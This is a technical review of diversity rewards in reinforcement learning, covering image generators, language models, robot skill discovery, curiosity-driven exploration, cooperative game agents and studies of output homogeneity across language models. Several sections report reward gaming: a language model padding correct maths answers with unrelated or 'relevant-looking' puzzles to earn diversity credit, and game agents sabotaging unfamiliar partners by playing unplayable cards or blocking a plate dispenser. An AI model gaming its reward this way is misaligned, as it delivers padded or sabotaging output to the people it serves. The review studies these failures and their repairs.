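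The lone image therefore gains about 2.0 more than an image in the largest cluster. PickScore, the quality score, averaged about 0.88 in the paper's tests. If training used the same scale, the difference would exceed the quality score, and a garbled image could get the highest reward by being alone in its cluster. Average quality did not fall in the experiments, so either the scales differed or such images were rare.

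On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiverseGRPO had a higher average DreamSim distance than GRPO (0.152 compared with 0.128) and a slightly higher PickScore (0.884 compared with 0.881). Liu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the baseline because they found that it slowed improvement too much for a direct comparison. DiverseGRPO's stronger constraint on early steps increased variety even without the diversity bonus, so the bonus accounts for only part of the gain.

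*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIFT, a method that adds a bonus based on each image's average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. DRIFT compares quality and difference with their group averages separately, rescales both, and adds them with a weight λ, so that changing the scale of the quality reward doesn't alter the balance between them. Because noisy or poor images can look very different from the others, DRIFT also caps the bonus.

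The paper presents a theorem that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the theorem applies only to rewards that cancel out over a complete sequence of steps. DRIFT's intermediate terms cancel, but a bonus for the diversity of the finished image remains. If one image has a quality of 0.9 and a difference score of 0, and another has 0.8 and 0.5, their totals with λ at 1 and no rescaling are 0.9 and 1.3, so the bonus changes which image training favours. Even if the theorem applied, a bonus that left the best policy unchanged could not make that policy more varied. The researchers acknowledge that DRIFT reduces collapse during training but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

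Two other parts of DRIFT increase variety. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a closely related half, which leaves out images with extreme rewards. It also adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, with PickScore as the reward, the complete method raised DreamSim distance from 0.380 under GRPO to 0.570, and the reward from 0.593 to 0.919 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to a note on the method, diversity was compared at equal reward and reward at equal diversity, so the two gains don't describe a single saved model.

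### Multiplying the advantage

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, multiply instead of adding. Their method first calculates each image's advantage, A, by comparing its reward with the group average. It then applies the rule

new advantage = A · d if A is positive, otherwise A

where d is the cosine distance to the most similar image in the group. The distance uses features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model.

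He and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. As in DARLING, multiplying removes the need for a weight to balance quality against difference. Multiplying only positive advantages keeps a poor image from gaining by being unusual.

GARDO's rule avoids the problem that plain multiplication caused in the earlier example, where seven identical correct answers were each worth 0.9 and one wrong answer was worth 0.3. The average is 0.825, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.075 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.525. The rule reduces the correct answers' advantages to zero because each has an exact copy, but it leaves the wrong answer's advantage at −0.525, so that answer becomes less likely.

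Because of this safeguard, GARDO can reward variety only when some images in a group score better than others. If every image earns the same reward, all advantages are zero, and multiplying them by d changes nothing. An additive bonus would still favour the unusual images.

GARDO also limits its KL penalty to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards look least trustworthy, and periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned to follow prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. The last column is a general quality score not used in training.

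| Training | Task score | Variety | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 21.8 | 9.70 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 15.6 | 6.73 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 21.7 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity factor | 0.95 | 20.0 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 25.0 | 9.27 |

The two GARDO rows show the effect of the diversity factor alone. It raised variety above the original model's level and improved general quality without lowering the task score. On a second task, rendering text correctly, it raised variety from 19.9 to 21.6, just below the original level. With a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, the full method reached a variety of only 14.6, compared with 13.9 for DiffusionNFT with an ordinary KL penalty. How much variety remains after training therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on the diversity factor.

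### Training only some of the denoising steps

DiverseGRPO keeps the early denoising steps close to those of the original model. Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) also find in *iADD* that these steps have the greatest influence, but they conclude that training should change them. They reason that a method limited to late steps has to distort the image more to gain the same reward. To preserve variety, iADD at first trains only 5 of the 20 steps, then 10, 15 and finally all 20.

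During training, iADD also splits partly finished images into several branches, drops the least promising and continues the rest. It has no explicit diversity term, so it can be used to test whether changing the training procedure can preserve variety instead. In one comparison, training any five of the 20 steps preserved more variety than training all of them, at a similar reward.

Neupane and colleagues also compared three methods that all used a KL penalty. The table gives each method's reward at a diversity of 1.285 and its diversity at a reward of 0.38. The reward measures how well an image matches its prompt according to CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

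| Method with a KL penalty | Reward at equal diversity | Diversity at equal reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 0.358 | 1.286 |
| B²-DiffuRL | 0.365 | 1.278 |
| iADD | 0.380 | 1.300 |

iADD leads in both columns, but its two figures are hard to reconcile. At a reward of 0.38, its diversity is 1.285 according to one column and 1.300 according to the other. That could happen if the scores fluctuated during training, but not if diversity fell steadily as the reward rose. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because all three methods include it. Neupane and colleagues report that iADD did better without the penalty but give no matching figures.

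The diversity measure is a version of the Inception Score, which rises when individual images are distinctive and the whole collection is varied. Neupane and colleagues calculate it from CLIP embeddings, so it shares features with the reward. Another weakness is that they pool images from many prompts, so a model could score well because its dogs differ from its dolphins, even if all its dogs look alike.

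LPIPS, a separate measure of visual difference, was averaged over 24 images per prompt. On prompts about animals, iADD scored 0.769 and DanceGRPO, a GRPO-based method, scored 0.762, but iADD's reward was slightly lower (0.383 compared with 0.389). Combining iADD with GRPO gave 0.778 for variety and 0.413 for reward. The combined result is better evidence of a benefit from iADD, because both figures exceed DanceGRPO's and training did not reward LPIPS. The improvement in variety is still only about 2%, and iADD on its own took 7.4 GPU hours to reach a reward that an older method, DDPO, reached in 2.6.

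### Measuring variety with the features that training rewarded

DiverseGRPO, DRIFT and GARDO each measured their main diversity gains with the same features they used during training to measure how much images differed. GARDO's test used new prompts and averaged the distances between all pairs of images, whereas its training used the distance to the nearest neighbour. Both used DINOv3 features, and the paper reports no other measure of diversity.

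DiverseGRPO's paper also uses a different set of features to measure the distance between the trained model's images and the original model's. This distance fell from 56.2 to 43.1, which suggests that the model kept more of its original range, though the measure does not directly compare images made for the same prompt. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) wrongly describes DiverseGRPO's gain of 13% to 18% as an improvement in the Vendi Score, but the original figure is for DreamSim.

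The DRIFT experiments compare all three methods on several measures. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned for HPSv2, another model of human preferences.

| Training | DreamSim distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.647 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.387 | 33.8 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.403 | 35.7 |
| GARDO | 0.410 | 31.7 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.407 | 31.5 |
| DRIFT | 0.446 | 39.0 |

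GARDO and DiverseGRPO produce more varied images than plain GRPO when measured by DreamSim, but less varied images when measured by the Vendi Score. DRIFT scores highest on both measures. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PickScore, its lead over GRPO with a KL penalty was 37% by DreamSim but under 3% by the Vendi Score. DRIFT's designers ran these tests.

The Vendi Score is an imperfect check. It cannot exceed the number of images in a set, and each prompt had only 40, so a score of 72.7 must come from pooling images from several prompts. It therefore partly measures differences between prompts, which a diversity term applied within each prompt does not directly reward. DRIFT also scored 30% higher than GRPO with a KL penalty on CLIP distance, but DreamSim is built partly from CLIP features, so that result is not fully independent of DreamSim.

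A diversity term can instead target one specific difference. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes DisCo, a method that compares the faces in images of several people and penalises faces that look too similar. This reward doesn't encourage variety in setting or composition, but a user can easily see whether the people look different.

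## How optimisers satisfy a diversity term without useful variety

A diversity term pays for any change that its measure counts as a difference, whether or not the change is useful. Suppose a change in the outputs raises the diversity score by ΔD and lowers the reward by Δr. If the KL penalty is ignored, the change raises the objective whenever

α · ΔD > Δr

A change that raises the diversity term without lowering reward improves the overall objective whenever the term's weight, α, is positive. Researchers have found such changes in language models, simulated robots, game-playing agents and teams of cooperating players.

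### Padding a correct answer

DQO rewards each answer for how much it increases the volume spanned by the group's embeddings. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with it on GSM8K, using only an automatic check of the final answer as the quality reward, the model learned to answer correctly and then keep writing. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the model must find the total. It correctly answered 110, then wrote out a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve it.

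The check covers only the final answer, but the embedding covers the whole text. In a group of four with α at 1, a plain correct answer that repeats the others receives a reward of 1.22. Adding unrelated text can raise its diversity credit from 0.22 to 0.69, which brings the total to 1.69. Because padding carries no penalty, it would still raise the reward at any lower positive α.

Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity credit by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, to reduce the credit for irrelevant text. The model switched to padding that looked relevant. After correctly working out that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, it added a new puzzle about how long Bobby walks his dog. If unrelated padding had a similarity of 0.3 to the prompt and padding about Bobby's dog had a similarity of 0.8, a credit of 0.69 would fall to 0.21 for the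 unrelated padding but only to 0.55 for the padding about the dog.

The padding stopped when a reward model scored the whole response, because extra text then lowered the quality score and Δr was no longer zero. Padding can still raise the overall objective if the diversity weight is large enough to outweigh the loss of quality. The collapse in quality on Dolly, described earlier, happened with a reward model in place. Using a reward model also replaces an exact check with a learned judge, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits DQO's use in reasoning tasks.

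Some of the variety that remained after the repair was superficial. GPT-4o-mini scored the repaired model 0.5 for diversity on GSM8K and the model trained on reward alone 0.2, citing numbered step headings and phrases such as "Let's denote the total number". It also mentioned different methods but did not name any. On Dolly, it praised the variety of formatting and lists. A reward model is unlikely to penalise such changes, so a model can still earn diversity credit by making them.

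### Paying only correct answers for diversity

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, kept the automatic check and restricted the diversity payment instead. Their method, DIVER, gives each answer the reward

r′ = r + λ · min(d, 0.65) · c

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is also 1 only if the answer is correct, and d measures how much the answer differs from the rest of its group. One version of d averages the difference in word sequences. Another is the share of the answer's formulas that appear in no other answer. The weight λ has a listed value of 0.1 and falls during training, so that the model explores early and concentrates on accuracy later.

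The paper compares four rules for giving the bonus. Giving it to all answers, or only to wrong ones, severely lowered test scores and made answers much longer, because long answers have more room for differences. Giving it to all answers with a length penalty limited their length, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving it only to correct answers avoided both problems.

With λ at 0.1, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.065, far less than the 1 for a correct answer. This small bonus probably did so much damage because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. When all eight answers are wrong, only the diversity bonus distinguishes them.

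Suppose all eight answers are wrong, and seven have a d of 0.3 while the eighth has 0.6. Their bonuses are 0.03 and 0.06. After scaling, the unusual answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38. Without a diversity term, a single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage as the unusual answer does here. Any positive λ gives this result, so reducing the weight doesn't help on problems the model cannot yet solve. Giving the bonus only to correct answers prevents this, because a group with no correct answers then produces no update.

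DIVER's rule does not prevent the padding that Chen and colleagues saw, because a correct answer followed by an irrelevant puzzle would still pass the check and qualify for the bonus. Hu and colleagues do not report padding under this rule, and the cap may be one reason. On test problems, the trained model's answers had an average word-sequence difference of 0.70, above the cap of 0.65, so padding would have added little or nothing to the bonus by that measure. Hu and colleagues did not test the cap or the falling weight separately, so their comparison supports only the restriction to correct answers.

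The paper also claims that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but its argument relies on the same theorem as DRIFT, the image method discussed earlier, and has the same gap.

DIVER averaged 43.1% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely words. With eight attempts, the figures were 60.8% and 57.4%. But the GRPO model's answers were more varied on all four measures in the paper, including two based on embeddings, so greater overall variety does not explain DIVER's lead. More of DIVER's variety may have been among correct answers, but the paper does not report diversity for correct answers alone.

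### Skills that differ only slightly

The same problem occurs when researchers train robots to develop a range of behaviours before giving them a task. In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) proposed a method called DIAYN, which rewards skills that a classifier can tell apart. At the start of each run, the training program picks a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy. The classifier then tries to identify z from the robot's state s, such as its position and posture. The reward is

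r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of picking that skill. With 50 equally likely skills, the second part adds log 50, or about 3.91. The first part is never positive, so the reward cannot exceed 3.91.

Suppose the 50 skills take a robot to 50 different points, and the classifier identifies the correct skill with a probability of 0.99. The reward is 3.90 whether the points are 1 centimetre or 100 metres apart. The robot could even get the same reward by standing still in 50 slightly different postures, if the classifier distinguished them equally well.

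DIAYN produced walking and jumping in simulation. Its entropy bonus for the robot's actions can push skills further apart, because random movements make neighbouring skills harder to distinguish, but only until the skills no longer overlap. Adding more skills raises the maximum reward slowly, to 4.61 for 100 skills, and does not require larger differences between them.

Seohong Park and colleagues (2022) tied the reward to distance in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. They argued that objectives like DIAYN's tend to favour static skills. Their method, LSD, represents each skill by a direction z and uses a learned function φ to turn each state into a point. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it earns

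r = ( φ(s′) − φ(s) ) · z

The function must also satisfy

‖ φ(a) − φ(b) ‖ ≤ ‖ a − b ‖

for any two states a and b. Without this condition, φ could stretch a movement of 1 centimetre into an arbitrarily large reward. Over a whole run, the intermediate points cancel and the total is (φ(end) − φ(start)) · z. If z has length 1, the robot can earn a total of 10 only by ending at least 10 units from where it started.

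Distance between states can be misleading when the states are camera images, because a change in lighting may alter more pixels than opening a door. METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine introduced in 2023, keeps LSD's reward but requires φ to change by at most 1 between consecutive states. Two states can then be no further apart under φ than the smallest number of steps between them. The robot therefore earns more for reaching states that take more steps to reach, however much their pixels differ. In the paper's simulations, a four-legged robot and a humanoid trained with METRA on camera images learned varied ways of moving.

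Both methods prevent the robot from earning a large reward for tiny differences, but they don't ensure that large differences are useful. Suppose a robot can open a door in 20 steps or push a slider through 1,000 notches, one per step. METRA would allow up to 1,000 units of reward for the slider and only 20 for the door, even though someone who wants a household robot would probably prefer one that opens the door.

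### Staying at a screen of random noise

Curiosity rewards encourage an agent to explore by paying it for observations that it cannot predict. A common form is the squared prediction error,

r = ‖ predicted next observation − actual next observation ‖²

As the predictor learns about a room, its error falls and the agent has a reason to go elsewhere. A screen of random noise never becomes predictable. If each pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25 per pixel. An agent rewarded only for prediction error therefore does best by staying at the screen. Lehman and Stanley's robots faced a similar distraction once they left the open maze.

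Burda and colleagues (2018) tested the problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The distraction made agents much slower to learn to reach the goal, although some still reached it consistently after long training.

One of the methods they tested tries to ignore irrelevant noise by learning image features that reveal which action the agent just took. This can filter out leaves moving in the wind, because the agent does not control them. It fails with the television because the agent's action changes the picture, but the agent cannot predict what will appear next.

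*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) trains several predictors and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. In a new room, the predictors have little experience, so they disagree. On the random pixels, they should all eventually predict 0.5, so their disagreement falls to zero even though their error remains 0.25. The noise may still attract the agent early on, but the reward ends once the predictors have learned the average.

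*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda and colleagues, 2018) trains one network to match the output of another whose random settings never change, instead of training it to predict the future. The agent receives a bonus when the match is poor. The correct output for a given image is always the same, so random changes between images no longer create an error that learning cannot remove. A stream of new noise images can still produce a bonus until the first network learns to handle noise in general. The method scored above the average human on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very infrequent rewards. However, its agents spent time moving around dangerous objects such as skulls, because surviving near them was rare in the agents' experience and so continued to produce a bonus.

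*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov et al., 2018) instead uses the number of steps between observations, rewarding the agent only for observations it could not quickly reach from those in its memory. Changing the channel takes one step, so once the screen is in memory, another channel should earn no reward. METRA's distance rule has a similar effect. If any noise image can follow any other, φ must place them all within a distance of 1 of each other, so a stationary agent can earn a total of at most 1 from the screen over the whole run.

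### Playing badly with unfamiliar partners

Cooperative games provide a measure of difference that depends on the task. In Overcooked, two cooks preparing and delivering meals in a shared kitchen need a convention, such as one staying near the stove while the other fetches ingredients. An AI player that knows only one convention may be a poor partner for people who use another, so researchers train teams that use different conventions.

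Counting differences in actions does not work well, because two teams can divide the tasks in the same way and merely walk different routes. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure incompatibility instead. If a player can join another team without lowering its score, the difference between the teams probably doesn't matter. A basic version of their objective for a new convention π is to maximise

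J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*)

Here J(π, π) is the score when both players use the new convention, and J(π, π*) is the score when one player uses it and the other uses π*, the most compatible earlier convention.

A team can raise this objective by learning to recognise unfamiliar partners and play badly with them. For example, a cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start. A partner from the same team picks it up, and the two then cook normally. If the partner leaves it there, the cook stops helping for the rest of the game. The signal barely lowers the team's score when its own members play together, so Δr is again close to zero. The two conventions may otherwise be almost identical.

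Sarkar and colleagues describe this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. Players trained to score badly with another team deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game early. Cui, Lupu and colleagues addressed the problem in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023). They want teams to be reasonable as well as diverse and skilled. Among other things, a reasonable team does not sabotage the game, and its performance falls only gradually with an unfamiliar partner.

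The repair, called ADVERSITY, uses the game's hidden information. It takes what a player has seen with an unfamiliar partner and constructs a situation in which the player could have seen the same thing with its own partner. The player then can't tell from those observations which partner it has, so it has no reliable signal for when to sabotage. This doesn't work in Overcooked, where both players can see everything.

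Sarkar and colleagues developed mixed-play for such games. In each training game, players first make moves with a random mix of familiar and unfamiliar partners. At a random moment, the game switches without warning to play within the team, and the players are rewarded for their score from then on. Players can no longer be sure from a missed signal that their partner is a stranger, so sabotage can reduce their own team's score. The full method, CoMeDi, gives this mixed-play score a weight β.

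The test game has two players on a line of five positions. They score by landing on the same position, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty.

| Weight β of mixed-play | Score within the team | Score with the first convention | Games in which a player stepped off | Perfect games with the first convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
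| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Mixed-play worked only with a suitable weight. At 0.25, players no longer stepped off the line, but they still made poor moves to lower their score with the other team. At 0.5, players using the new convention reached the maximum score of 2 within their own team. At 1, training often reproduced the first convention.

A study with 25 people provides more direct evidence that the resulting variety was useful. In an Overcooked kitchen where players had to avoid blocking each other, people scored an average of 3.68 with an agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions, higher than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner. They averaged 2.48 with an agent trained on conventions learned without mixed-play, 2.24 with one based on differences in actions, and 2.08 with one trained through ordinary team play. CoMeDi's conventions were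 not all equally useful. In the situations that Sarkar and colleagues could match to one of its eight conventions, ordinary team play was the best match half the time, and three conventions were never the best match.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that the diversity method CoMeDi did not always prevent sabotage. In a smaller Overcooked kitchen, CoMeDi players scored 220 with their own teammates but only 2 with players from another team. The CoMeDi players stood in front of the plate dispenser so that the other cook could not finish any meals.

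The difference may lie in how easily a player can undo the sabotage. Stepping off the line ends the game, which does a lot of harm if the partner turns out to be a teammate. A cook who blocks the dispenser can move aside when the partner starts to behave in a familiar way, and the team loses only a little time. Mixed-play penalises blocking the dispenser much less. The two sets of results do not necessarily conflict, because Lauffer and colleagues ran CoMeDi themselves, with a different setup and kitchen from those in the main user study.

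One proposed fix allows a policy only if it is the best response to at least one possible partner. In a small example, one player chooses A or B and the other chooses C, D or E. The rule excludes E because it gives both players −1 whatever the first player does and is never the best choice. The rule allows D, even if the current partner plays A, because D is the best response to a partner who plays B.

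Lauffer and colleagues apply the rule by giving each player a separate training partner. The player learns only to score well with this partner, while the partner adjusts its own behaviour to steer the player towards a strategy that won't work with the other team. The program discards these partners after training. In the small kitchen, the resulting players scored 240 whether they were paired with a teammate or with a player from the other team. The researchers conclude that this kitchen allows very little genuine variety.

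In a second game, players earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour. The method produced one team that preferred red coins and another that preferred green ones. When players from different teams met, they first collected different colours, then adapted and earned part of the reward. CoMeDi's players earned nothing with players from other teams.

These results are encouraging, but the formal rule does not exclude sabotage in a game where a partner can force a score of zero. If a partner blocks the plate dispenser throughout the game, every policy scores zero, so every policy is a best response to that partner, including one that also blocks the dispenser. The success must therefore depend partly on how training works. One possible reason is that a partner who always causes a score of zero gives the player nothing to learn from. The method also includes some practice with the other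 teams in which good scores are rewarded, and this directly discourages sabotage.

A related experiment shows that the rule can still favour trivial differences. Lauffer and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in a fixed player in the small kitchen. The fixed player's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise. The opponent moved anticlockwise, a sensible way to cook, and the score fell from 240 to 4.6. A person would probably step aside and carry on, so this measure had found a weakness in the fixed player rather than a very different way to share the work.

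### The value missing from the measure

Sarkar and colleagues derive a formula that identifies what these objectives leave out. Suppose an AI player can choose whichever learned convention best suits its partner. Adding a convention π improves its expected score by at least

p(π) · [ J(π, π) − J(π, π*) ]

where p(π) is the chance that a real partner would use that convention. Training maximises the part in brackets, with an adjustable weight, but leaves out p(π) because nobody knows its value beforehand. A team that sabotages strangers can make the bracket large, yet p(π) is close to zero because hardly anyone plays that way.

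The other objectives also don't account for how much someone would value the difference. Few people want a puzzle about Bobby's dog after the answer to their question, or 50 nearly identical postures from a robot. An agent learns nothing useful by watching more noise, even though noise is unpredictable.

Some repairs stop the measure from rewarding a particular shortcut. DIVER gives no bonus for unusual wrong answers, METRA limits the reward for states that are only a few steps apart, and predictors stop disagreeing about noise once they have learned to predict its average. For these shortcuts, ΔD is zero or tightly limited, so raising α does little to bring them back. ADVERSITY removes the information needed for selective sabotage, as long as the game has enough hidden information.

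Scoring the whole response and adding mixed-play both penalise a shortcut, so the result depends on the weights and on whether the reward model or the random switch exposes the shortcut. None of the repairs measures whether a difference is useful, so other useless differences can still earn a reward under each one.

A higher diversity score after a repair is not evidence that the repair worked. CoMeDi minimises the score between teams to make them diverse. In the small kitchen, that score was 2 for CoMeDi's players and 240 for those of Lauffer and colleagues, so CoMeDi's players looked far more diverse. Only watching the games revealed that CoMeDi's players were blocking the plates.

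## Why variety within one model does not ensure variety across models and users

A diversity term computed from one model's samples cannot detect whether another model produces the same outputs. Suppose two models write the same ten stories, each story equally often. Two stories from the same model differ 90% of the time, the best diversity score that ten stories allow, but someone who uses both models can still get only ten stories. If the second model wrote ten different stories instead, its score would be the same, but the two models together would offer twenty.

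Measuring variety within each model can also miss variety across models. If a hundred models each repeated a different story, every model would score zero, though together they would offer a hundred stories.

More variety within models does make coincidences between them rarer. If C is the collision probability defined earlier, the chance that one answer from model p matches one from model q is

M(p, q) = Σ p(a) · q(a) ≤ √( C(p) · C(q) )

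In the example, C is 0.1 for both models, so people who use different models get the same story at most 10% of the time. A diversity term that lowers C also lowers this limit, but it doesn't make the models' lists of stories differ.

The benefit of variety within one model also depends on how people are spread across models. If they are spread evenly over 25 models, only 4% of pairs of people use the same one. If one model has 60% of users and four others have 10% each, 40% of pairs share a model, and repetition within the most-used model matters much more.

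### What the Artificial Hivemind study measured

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, with 50 answers per model to each prompt. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's answers exceeded 0.8.

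Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81. Both opened advertisements for a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models also produced an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they come from the same company.

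The best-known example uses the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and found two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

For each prompt, they also selected the 50 most similar answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own style.

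Min-p, a word-selection method designed to increase variety, reduced the most extreme repetition but left 61.2% of similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues concluded that lasting solutions have to come from training.

### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the finding of two clusters, the baseline and the conclusion about training. They repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, covering the topic of time and eleven others chosen in advance. A two-dimensional plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, and three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all found more than two groups.

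They also had a language model record what each answer compared time to, using 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had given them from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90.2% of these, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in only 3.3%. The second cluster therefore describes the data poorly, and the answers are even more alike than the clusters suggested.

The 15 newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their answers. The rest included many rarer comparisons, but 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Of the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, so this example overstates how similar models' metaphors usually are.

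The objection to the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarities with those between answers to unrelated prompts, which average between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers about time share a subject, vocabulary and rough length, so they would easily exceed that level even if their ideas had nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the ideas were separated.

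The original study's 61.2% is two to three times as high, so some of the effect remains. The comparison is rough, because the 61.2% may describe averages (the original study's charts sort prompts by average similarity), while the stricter baseline describes single pairs. The 61.2% also comes from answers by the same model, which makes it evidence of repetition within models. The lowest average similarity between two models is 0.71, about the level of answers with different ideas, so embeddings provide little evidence that the least similar pairs of models share ideas.

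The count of eight models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If answers did not depend on which model wrote them, the 50 most similar would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between that figure and the minimum of one, and nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 truly different writers.

Jiang and colleagues list some of these weaknesses as limitations of their study. They say the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may not capture all of its variation.

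### What prompting changed

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study tested no change to training, so it could not show that training was the remedy. Min-p is weak evidence against methods that take less compute than training, because when Schaeffer and colleagues re-analysed the human ratings from min-p's own designers, they found no gain in diversity. The experiments with diversity rewards described earlier show that training can reduce repetition, but they measured variety only within each model.

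To test a method that takes fewer resources, the researchers reworded the metaphor prompt in five ways. In the strongest version, they told the model it was a poet known for startling images. They measured variety by effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings occupy.

| What effective rank measured | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from one model, averaged over models | 17.4 | 28.9 |
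| Differences between the models' average answers | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| All models' answers together | 43.7 | 120.2 |

Measured variety rose in every row, but it rose least between models. Another measure, based on average distance, showed no increase in variety between models.

The evidence for new ideas is weaker still. A language model labelled the main idea of each answer, and the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Among the answers the model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to at least 39% under the strongest prompts, and nobody checked whether the answers were still good.

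### Comparing models with people

A river is an old and common metaphor for time, so people might repeat it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers and did not use them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) takes its human baseline from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. It uses 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt and 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models. The table shows its results alongside those of Schaeffer and colleagues, all measured with the same embedding model.

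| Two answers compared | Similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, models' answers with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model twice | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

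The fair comparison is between a pair of models and a pair of people, which gives a gap of 0.093. The larger gap in the last row comes from comparing one model's repeated answers with answers by different people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises another study for a similar mismatch.

Two models were more alike than two people in 12 of the 13 languages, all but Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were above the human level of similarity. The other eight pairs involved very small models that often wrote incoherent text outside English.

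Part of the gap may reflect style. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. When Davey and colleagues checked repetition within models using answers cut to equal length, the gap hardly changed, but they did not repeat this check across different models. In the table, models' answers are more similar than two people's answers, even when the models' ideas differ. This would fit with models sharing a way of writing, but the comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different prompts.

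Comparing one-word answers avoids the problem of style. Parikh gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in 14 categories for which the full range of human answers is available. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The people were American undergraduates around 2004. They listed as many examples as they could, so their task was not identical to the models'. A broader group of people would probably have varied more.

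Models may differ in wording while agreeing in content. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared how much answers differ between models with how much they differ within one model, using random pairs as a reference. A higher score means the two differences are closer in size. The score was 0.905 for embeddings, which mainly capture meaning, but 0.341 for BLEU, which compares word sequences. If the random pairs answered different prompts, the embedding score has the same weak baseline as the original Hivemind study.

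### Models share second choices too

A diversity term within one model would push some of its answers away from its most common one. Parikh's census suggests that two models could both become more varied and still move towards the same few alternatives. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard, and when they named an inventor other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. Asked for an unusual fruit, 44 models gave 12 different fruits instead of the four they gave to the plain request, but durian made up 44% of the answers and the top three made up 84%.

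Some of this agreement exists before developers train models to follow instructions. In three open model families, Parikh ranked the six or so most common answers in each category by the probability that the base model gave them. The answer most popular among all 105 models ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Word frequency does not explain the choice, because the most popular answer was a more common word than the models' other answers in only 14 of 96 categories.

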